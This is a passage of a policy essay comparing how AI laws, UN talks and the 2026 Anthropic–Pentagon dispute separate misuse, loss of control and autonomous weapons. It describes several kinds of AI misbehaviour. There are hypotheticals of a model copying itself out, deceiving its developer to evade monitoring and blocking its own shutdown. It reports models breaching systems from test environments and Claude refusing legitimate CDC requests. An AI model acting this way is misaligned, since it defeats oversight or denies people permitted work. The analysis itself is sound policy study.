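In 2020 Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, used science fiction to dismiss the campaign. He said that activists had built their message around "Skynet" imagery because it had emotional force. If that was what they meant by "killer robots", he asked, "who wouldn't be opposed to them?" He then denied that the world was on a slippery slope to Skynet.

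In remarks quoted by Solovyeva and Hynek, Ford, an opponent of the campaign, comes close to conflating autonomous weapons with misalignment. Ford casts doubt on the case for a ban by pointing to how unlikely a machine rebellion is. But the campaign's main arguments concern civilian deaths and legal responsibility, which would matter even if no machine ever disobeyed an order. The *Terminator* pictures made this reply easier, so the mixing did some harm. Ford's remarks don't show that the mixing changed American policy, because the United States had already given military and humanitarian reasons for developing the weapons.

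In their statements of 2017 and 2018, Russia and China said that the weapons did not exist or lacked a definition. They did not mention rebellious machines. Opponents' reported objections in November 2026 concerned existing law, voluntary norms and procedure, and none of those objections depends on treating autonomous weapons as science fiction.

There is equally little sign that fear of losing control of AI won governments over. Among the supporters of a ban, Iraq warned of a catastrophic arms race, Brazil said that some of the weapons would violate humanitarian law, and the Holy See argued that a machine could never be morally responsible. Ecuador came closest to expressing that fear when it told the UN in 2020 that military AI raised problems of "control", but it listed control beside proportionality and accountability, which suggests that it meant the word as weapons lawyers do. In the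 statements that Solovyeva and Hynek quote, no government says that a weapon might resist its owners. The quotations are short, so some ministers may have had that fear without expressing it there.

Recent appeals use similar language. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported an August appeal that warned of a "moral red line". Three days after the Geneva conference, Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the ICRC (2026), told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond "the limits of human control". Both objections could apply to a weapon that follows its programming perfectly.

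A major power might take an argument about misalignment more seriously than one about foreign civilians, because a weapon that ignores orders also endangers the army that owns it. But the army could deal with that risk by testing the weapon better or refusing to deploy it. It would need a treaty only if competition with its rivals kept it from doing either.

### Attention, money and signatures

The argument that the mixing helped depends mostly on the people it brought in. According to Rosert and Sauer, governments almost unanimously credit campaigners with getting autonomous weapons onto the UN's arms control agenda. Human Rights Watch and other disarmament groups did much of that work before the open letters of 2015. The AI researchers added technical authority, and the famous signatories attracted reporters.

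By the time Solovyeva and Hynek wrote, 4,502 AI and robotics researchers had signed the 2015 weapons letter. Signatories of a pledge that began in 2018 went further by promising not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge attracted 247 organisations, including Google DeepMind, and 3,253 individuals. Signing takes little effort, but a promise from people who could build the weapons is more valuable than general support from others.

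The financial benefit is harder to measure, because nobody can say how much money or attention the campaign would have found elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's support did help the campaign, which gained *Slaughterbots*, a widely watched film it did not have to produce. The institute was still involved in November 2026, when Max Tegmark blamed the CCW's consensus rule for what he called an "empty agreement".

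Most of these benefits came from sharing supporters rather than from confusing the two problems. Researchers could sign the weapons letter without believing that AI might escape human control. Fear of superintelligence may explain why the Future of Life Institute existed and had money, but the campaign could benefit from the institute without repeating that fear. The harm came mainly from using the same pictures for both problems, which gave officials such as Ford something easy to criticize and may have made the weapons seem less urgent in the 2010s, when fewer armies depended on them.

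### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold thinks governments serious about a treaty must now look outside the CCW. Rosert and Sauer advised against this in 2020 because too few states supported a ban and none was leading the effort. They cited a theory that new international norms spread quickly once about a third of all states, including influential ones, have accepted them. If the campaign's count of 98 states is roughly right, about half of the world's governments are at least open to a binding instrument, but most of the countries with the most powerful armies are not among them.

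Talks elsewhere would help show which explanation is right, because the United States and Russia would no longer have a veto. If supporters quickly agreed on a text, the two countries' opposition would turn out to have been the main obstacle. If supporters still could not agree on which weapons to cover, that would support the argument by both pairs of researchers that the difficulty of defining autonomy matters more.

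A treaty without the major powers would not bind the armies most able to build the weapons. Rosert and Sauer wrote that the landmine treaty had influenced even governments that never joined it. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left that treaty because they fear a Russian attack. Governments that joined a treaty on autonomous weapons would also be tempted to leave if Russia kept building such weapons.

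## What has the mixing done to laws on misuse and loss of control?

Legislators in the European Union, California and New York passed laws on misuse and loss of control while diplomats in Geneva argued over autonomous weapons. Politicians sometimes conflated these problems in speeches and hearings, but very little of that confusion reached the laws, because a law has to define what a company must prevent, and "AI risk" is too vague for that.

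The broad language remains mainly in statements of principle and voluntary agreements, which nobody has to enforce. The statutes are weak in a different way, because they leave most military AI to international law, which has no treaty on autonomous weapons.

### What the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of these laws. It bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open the Act, distinguishes deliberate misuse from unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The code of practice that helps companies comply also lists loss of control separately from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

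The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a targeting system only to armies therefore doesn't have to comply, but a company that sells surveillance software to both an army and a police force does. If an army uses a commercial chatbot to draw up lists of targets, the Act doesn't govern that use, but the chatbot's maker keeps its duties as the developer of a general-purpose model.

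Another recital explains the exclusion by saying that EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence too. The EU's exclusion was already in the European Commission's first draft in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, so confusion about killer robots did not cause it.

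The US Congress has directly addressed one military use of AI. Its defence policy law for 2025 states, as policy and with no penalty attached, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The law doesn't need to distinguish between the reasons a machine might launch a missile, because a compulsory human step would be a barrier whether a sensor failed, an enemy hacked the system, or the system pursued a goal nobody intended. That step would not help if AI had misled the person taking it.

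The table compares these laws with two state laws on the most capable models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| | Misuse | Misalignment and loss of control | Autonomous weapons | Does it exclude military use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | No, if they are purely military | Yes, if the use is exclusively military |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but only some kinds | Yes | Only if a very large general-purpose model runs them | Partly, through an exemption for lawful federal activity |
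| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| US policy on nuclear launch | Not directly | Only as a possible cause of a launch | Only for nuclear weapons | No; military use is its whole subject |

### California's definition, clause by clause

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". Most existing autonomous weapons, such as landmines and drones that home in on radar, contain no such model, so the law does not cover them.

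A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier version set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a California Assembly analysis. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of the things in the table below. The examples assume the harm is large enough to count.

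| What the model does | Main problem | An example that counts | An example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Misuse | A chatbot guides a terrorist through making nerve gas | A chatbot guides a terrorist through building explosive drones |
| Carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision | Misuse or misalignment | An AI agent left running overnight shuts down hospital computers | A hacker directs the same attack at every step |
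| Evades the control of its developer or user | Loss of control | A model copies itself to outside servers and disrupts a power grid while engineers try to stop it | A model disrupts the grid because its user told it to, under that user's supervision |

The clause on weapons covers the kinds people usually associate with mass killing but leaves out conventional weapons, however many people they kill. The swarm of cheap drones that Anthony Aguirre feared would therefore count only if a frontier model flew the drones without supervision or escaped control, not if a model had only helped design them.

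The clause on unsupervised conduct applies whenever nobody was supervising the AI agent, regardless of who wanted the harm. It therefore covers misuse, such as a criminal telling an agent to attack a hospital and going to bed, as well as misalignment, such as an agent attacking the hospital while doing a harmless task.

Under that approach, a hacker who directs the agent step by step is supervising it, so on a plain reading the attack no longer counts, even if just as many patients die. The legislature may not have intended this, since its findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers. Human supervision is a sensible safeguard against a system that misbehaves, but not against a supervisor who uses the system to commit a crime.

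The clause on evading control requires no hostile intention, consciousness or general intelligence. Its boundary with misuse is unclear. When a user tricks a model into ignoring its developer's safety rules, the model has arguably evaded the developer's control, even though it is doing what the user wants. SB 53 also uses the phrase "loss of control" in its reporting rules without defining it.

Those rules also separate the problems in what companies must report. A "critical safety incident" must be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model and loss of control both count if they lead to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A second California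 Assembly analysis explains that late amendments limited some of the other categories to incidents that cause actual harm. So a company would probably not have to report an AI agent that openly copied itself out of a bank's computers and hurt nobody, but it might have to if the agent lied to its developer to do it.

The same amendments added the exemption for "lawful activity of the federal government", which covers the armed forces but is not limited to them. This exemption is hard to apply to a misaligned weapon. Suppose the Pentagon lawfully put a frontier model in charge of a fleet of drones, and the model evaded control and killed 60 civilians. Its developer could argue that the risk came from a lawful military operation. Survivors could reply that it came from the model evading control, which nobody had authorised, and the text doesn't settle which side is right.

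The exemption is also limited to the definition of catastrophic risk. Loss of control that causes even one death is a reportable incident whether or not it meets that definition. In one version of the hypothetical strike on the aid workers' truck, a general-purpose system had blocked its own shutdown. If that system were a frontier model, its developer would apparently have to report the four deaths to California's Office of Emergency Services, unless federal secrecy rules or a military contract prevented it.

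SB 53 separates misuse from loss of control more in its definitions than in its duties. A company writes one plan for all the risks and decides what to do about each. The plan must address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, but it could still cover biological weapons at length and evasion only briefly. The legislature chose this approach because the law's purpose is transparency. Readers of the plans will have to notice when a company has prepared for misuse and neglected misalignment.

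New York has copied California's distinctions. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered weapons of mass destruction and crimes by unsupervised models, but had no separate category of catastrophic harm for a model that evades control. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two states now define catastrophic risk the same way. New York also adopted California's wording on models that deceive their developers, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces. Companies therefore have only one definition to follow, but New York's law now has the same gap as California's for attacks that hackers supervise.

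### From the hearing room to the bill

Legislators were much less careful when they spoke. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a US Senate judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant "the effect on jobs".

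Altman answered by talking about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", which left open whether criminals, armies or the machines themselves would do the harm.

At the same hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham argued for an agency that would license AI, then asked whether AI could let a drone select its own target. Altman replied, "I think we shouldn't allow that." Graham asked whether it could be done, and Altman said, "Sure." A viewer could easily have assumed that the proposed licences would deal with such drones, but licensing companies that sell chatbots would not stop an army from building the drones. Neither man drew a false conclusion, so the exchange itself was not conflation.

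Witnesses at the subcommittee's hearing that July separated the problems more clearly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected people to be able to misuse AI for biological attacks within two or three years, and thought the difficulty of controlling more autonomous systems was further off. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio distinguished four things that determine how much harm a system could do: who has access to it, whether its goals match its makers' intentions, how intelligent it is, and what it can do in the world. In these terms, arming a system changes what it can do but not its goals.

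Stuart Russell proposed to senators separate rules for weapons and misalignment. He wanted a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and a compulsory off-switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves.

In September 2023, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation that included licences, legal liability, export controls and "safety brakes" for high-risk uses. It left out the ban on killing algorithms, probably in part because other committees oversee the armed forces. Dividing AI among committees makes a confused bill less likely, but each committee can leave out issues that belong to another.

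Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems. It lists loss of control separately from the danger that foreign adversaries or terrorists will turn a system into a weapon. But it defines loss of control so broadly that the term covers any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200 would qualify, even though anyone could switch it off.

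The contrast between speech and text is clearer in the nuclear debate. When Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House introduced a bill on nuclear launch in April 2023, Markey said that people alone should hold the power to launch nuclear weapons, "not robots". The bill, which did not mention robots, would have denied funding for any autonomous weapon that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for one, without meaningful human control. It defined that control as control over the targets and over when, where and how the weapon is used. This was an ordinary rule about who makes decisions, although the word "robots" could suggest a machine rebellion.

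Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction from AI to the European Parliament in September 2023. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, cite this as evidence that stories of catastrophe are influencing policy. Von der Leyen also said that AI had uses "both civilian and military". Parliament was then negotiating the AI Act, and a listener could have concluded that the Act would cover both extinction and weapons. The final law addresses misalignment, but it keeps the exclusion for military AI that the Commission proposed in 2021.

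Bareis and colleagues also describe SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, as having a "distinctly alarmist" frame. They report critics' view that such bills direct American policy towards speculative threats, a version of the claim that extinction talk distracts people. SB 1047 does have a link to the extinction warning, since the Center for AI Safety issued the warning and helped to draft the bill. But the warning was a single sentence, while the bill had to specify what developers should prevent. Most of the harms it defined were concrete ones that people could cause with a working system, such as mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered serious crimes by models acting with limited human oversight.

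Some of SB 1047's remedies would have worked against more than one problem. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and be able to shut down computers training an advanced model, according to the California Assembly analysis. That could have stopped either a criminal's project or a training run that had gone wrong. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. He did not accuse it of confusing weapons with misalignment. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

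### What does "human control" cover in 2026?

In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Taken literally, the principle would rule out many autonomous weapons, but the accompanying proposals concern civilian developers.

Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". One addresses misalignment and loss of control by requiring that "AI does what we want" and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Another addresses misuse by requiring that AI benefit the public and stay "out of the hands of bad actors". The other two, openness about risks and independent checks on developers, could help with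 either problem. None mentions weapons, and an autonomous weapon that kills the people its army wants dead could meet the requirement that AI "does what we want".

Burnham used "control" in two senses. He warned of AI that could build its successors "without human control", meaning with little or no human involvement. He also warned that people might be unable to control the result, meaning unable to correct or stop it. This was not conflation, because he connected the two senses by arguing that AI might improve itself in ways people couldn't fully understand.

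His evidence also matched his claims. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). That supports a warning about loss of control. Burnham also mentioned a recent cyberattack on the government department that pays benefits and pensions, which he thought was carried out with the help of AI tools. He used it to argue for better cyber defences, not as evidence that AI was escaping control.

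The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a more misleading name but more precise contents. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump had ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, explains that the term here means AI in general.

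Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person. In the new official vocabulary, "super intelligence" also covers spam filters and the software that guides drones. With that meaning, the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence would become a call to prohibit all AI. The new usage may confuse public debate more than any *Terminator* picture, because it removes the usual word for what people worried about misalignment fear most.

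Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the accord also has a plainer title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including risks involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to prevent models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. Internal teams and outside auditors are to check whether these controls work, and a committee of independent directors is to oversee them. These commitments address misuse and misalignment, and Mascellino reports none on autonomous weapons.

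The promise about hacking is the most specific, probably because it followed incidents that showed companies what they needed to prevent. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had also reported incidents in which models reached beyond their tests.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation, but cautions that it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. The accord sorts the problems fairly well, but this matters less because nobody can enforce it.

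### Broad support and missing rules

Broad language makes agreement easier. A government worried about fraud and a government worried about runaway AI can both accept that humans should stay in control. Six competing companies could sign a two-page accord partly because it left the details for later. After issuing a broad statement on extinction, the Center for AI Safety helped write a bill that included definitions. Vague language can be a useful start if someone later defines it.

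A broad phrase causes trouble when it is written into a legal duty unchanged. If a law simply required "human control" of every AI system, a bank might have to employ someone to approve each of a fraud detector's decisions, which would add cost without making a misaligned model elsewhere any safer. A criminal who used a chatbot to plan an attack would already satisfy the requirement. For a weapon, compliance would depend on whether a commander who switches it on and walks away is still in control. The EU's AI Act avoids this by requiring, more narrowly, that makers of high-risk systems design them so that a human overseer can interrupt them, for example with a stop button. A stop button won't restrain a system that can resist shutdown, but a manufacturer can build one and an inspector can test it.

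Broad language can also make people think that a law covers military AI when it doesn't. Armies still have other rules to follow, since humanitarian law applies to every weapon and the Pentagon has its own directive. But humanitarian law does not require developers to test models for misalignment, and a president can order the Pentagon to rewrite its directive, as Trump did in June 2026.

The division between civilian and military AI was easier to defend when armies bought specialised systems from specialised companies. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's June directive on AI in national security. An office in Sacramento and military planners can now use the same general-purpose model. If training has given the model a goal that nobody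 intended, it could carry that goal into both uses, though different laws would govern them.

This division exists because national governments wanted to keep control of their own defence, and because a US state has little power over federal forces. The mixing did not create it, but broad statements hide it, which makes it easier for politicians to avoid saying who is responsible for a misaligned model in military use.

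The G20 governments could deal with this by stating whether the "AI systems" in the Manchester Compact include military ones. Including them would make the compact harder to agree on, because two G20 members, the United States and Russia, opposed negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva two weeks before Burnham spoke. Leaving them out would probably win more signatures, but "always" would then have an exception for armed systems, where losing control could kill people immediately.

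## What did the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

Laws on advanced AI do not regulate most military uses, so Anthropic tried to limit two of them, autonomous weapons and surveillance, by contract. The company is known for research on misalignment, but its public dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was about those two uses. The two sides argued mainly about which people should decide how to use AI, and less about whether AI might defy people.

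### From a contract clause to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the military's contract terms came to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security risk. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

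That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no* reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told CBS the company already supported about 98 to 99 percent of potential uses. The AI strategy that Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026 required an "any lawful use" clause in all the Pentagon's AI contracts.

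Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts for three months. The Next Web (2026) quotes an email in which Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". By "align" he meant that the two organisations should agree.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's demands. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei refused on 26 February. Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest draft had made "virtually no progress" on the company's two limits, according to PBS News' *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede'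 to Pentagon's demands, CEO says* (2026).

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. Michael was still negotiating, and on 4 March he wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

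Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI had reportedly accepted the new terms before the deadline (The Verge Today, *AI vs. the Pentagon*, 2026). OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal hours after the government broke with Anthropic. In a memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

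### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On weapons, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argues mainly that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets without people. Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he did not argue that they are always wrong. He also supported the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine and offered to help the Pentagon make AI more reliable.

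The limit could therefore end once the technology improved, although the statement doesn't specify how low the error rate would have to be. The limit also applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon could still build autonomous weapons with other software. The statement offers little support for the view that no machine should ever decide to kill.

The word "reliable" covers both mistakes and misalignment. Both sides in the California case accepted that models like Claude can "diverge from the goals of the people that trained them", and that the risk grows when nobody supervises them. Amodei's argument connects weapons with misalignment without conflating them. He did not claim that Claude would turn on its operators, and his argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a person who can stop a strike is useful whether the fault is a mistake or a misaligned goal.

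The main objection to surveillance was that it would be wrong even if Claude did it perfectly. Amodei said the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Such surveillance is misuse, and a more obedient model would only make it more efficient.

Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is a worry about reliability. But that worry can't explain why the limit protected only Americans, since a model that collects too much at home would presumably do so abroad too. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* asked whether Anthropic thought mass surveillance of everyone else was "just fine". Amodei's statement supports lawful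 foreign intelligence work, so the limit rests mostly on a view about how a democracy should treat its own citizens.

Amodei had made a similar argument about weapons before the deadline. In a January essay, he warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and asked for "bright red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance. He also said publicly that he worried about drone swarms because constitutional protections in the armed forces depend on people. Noel Sharkey had made much the same point for the campaign against killer robots when he argued that soldiers can refuse to fire on their own people.

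Better models would weaken the reliability argument for this limit but strengthen the argument about tyranny, because a swarm that never missed and never refused would be even more useful to a tyrant. Someone who accepted only the reliability argument should therefore eventually let Claude fire weapons, but anyone who accepted the argument about tyranny should still object, however reliable the models became.

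The contract also affected what counted as misuse, at least under Google DeepMind's definition, which depends on what the developer intended. A general who used Claude for surveillance that was lawful but prohibited by the contract would be misusing it. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", the same surveillance might not have counted as misuse, even though it would have affected the people being watched in the same way.

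### The Pentagon's case

DW reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in either use Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the limits would have barely restricted the Pentagon in practice, but its officials objected to a company setting them.

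Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, made the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of essential technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

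The democratic argument is serious, because voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, and another company might impose limits that most of them would hate. But "lawful" is a weak safeguard where the law is outdated, as in Amodei's example of purchased data. The democratic argument is also a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason to stop military contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

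Michael also objected that no commander under missile attack would want to wait for a call to Anthropic. He said the company's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to a limit. Amodei tried to treat defensive weapons differently from offensive ones, but Michael wrote that the military recognised no such distinction. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic had never sought a part in operational decisions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that the company had asked for more than its usage limits.

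The dispute also involved trust. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, Michael wrote that the questions raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

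In his memo of 2 March, Michael went further, warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war, or leave "hidden biases or backdoors" in it. A model that worked against its users in this way might look misaligned to a soldier, but this would be sabotage, because the developer would have intended the behaviour. Alignment research helps developers get the behaviour they want, so it would not protect a customer from a hostile developer. The customer would need to test each model and control when a new one is installed.

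The government did not dispute that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The record also made clear that the limits on the military's use of Claude existed only as written terms. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) described them as partly built into Claude, which makes a sudden refusal in battle sound more likely than it was.

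The government did have one example of Claude obstructing its work. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests malice. The incident shows that a restriction meant to prevent misuse can also block legitimate government work.

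| Reason | Who gave it | Kind of problem | Would a more reliable model remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude is not reliable enough to fire weapons unsupervised | Anthropic | Mistakes, and possibly misalignment | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons could help a government oppress its own people | Amodei, mainly before the deadline | Misuse | No; it could make the danger worse |
| Mass surveillance of Americans undermines democracy | Anthropic | Misuse | No |
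| Claude could collect more data than its user intended | Anthropic | Mistakes, and possibly misalignment | Yes |
| A supplier should not restrict lawful military uses | The Pentagon | Who has authority | No |
| Anthropic could secretly alter or disable Claude | The Pentagon | Sabotage | No |

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because actions under the two laws Hegseth had used must be challenged in different courts. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the appeals court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The two courts' final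 rulings, issued a month apart, also conflict.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product and so deny its function |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
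| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Anthropic lost, by two votes to one |

Lin thought the government's conduct showed that it did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security days before he declared it a danger, and Michael had kept negotiating. By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cyber defence. The last point is weaker, because a government might let a company help find software flaws without trusting it in battle.

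Judges in the D.C. Circuit were more worried about the technology. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had said something similar when it argued against unsupervised weapons. But all such models are unpredictable, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than its competitors. Excluding only Anthropic for unpredictability would be conflation, because a general weakness of AI is not evidence that one supplier will interfere with its product.

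Katsas's majority opinion, which Rao joined, did supply a connecting argument. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. On the majority's reading of the law, Anthropic's "noble intentions" made no difference. The argument is coherent, but it would apply to every company that trains a model to refuse anything. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

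Katsas also wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. People who work on loss of control mostly fear the reverse, a system that keeps running when its operators want it to stop. A reliable off-switch would help with that fear, but if the supplier held the switch, it would increase the risk Katsas described.

Neither ruling settled whether Claude was fit to fire weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not responded by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to a rehearing. Until it does, the designation it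 upheld keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on use by federal agencies and the boycott by contractors. The government has not shunned Anthropic altogether, as the company signed the White House accord on AI four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit.

### Whose "safety"?

Much of the coverage used the word "safety" for both of Anthropic's limits. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Defense News, described a battle over "safety guardrails" and a company in trouble for its views on "AI safety". Lin's order has a heading about Anthropic's role in "ensuring AI safety" in war and surveillance. The word fits the argument that Claude is too unreliable to fire weapons, but it fits surveillance less well because the danger there comes from a system that works as intended.

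The reports specified what Anthropic had refused to allow, which many stories about "AI risk" fail to do. The Verge's headline mentioned both "killer robots" and mass surveillance, and Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) told Indian readers that Claude could not "spy on Americans en masse or kill without a human hand". Autonomous weapons may have received too much of the attention. In the leaked memo, as Coinlive summarises it, Amodei said the talks had ended over a clause on bulk data analysis. This is only Anthropic's account, but it suggests that surveillance was the last obstacle.

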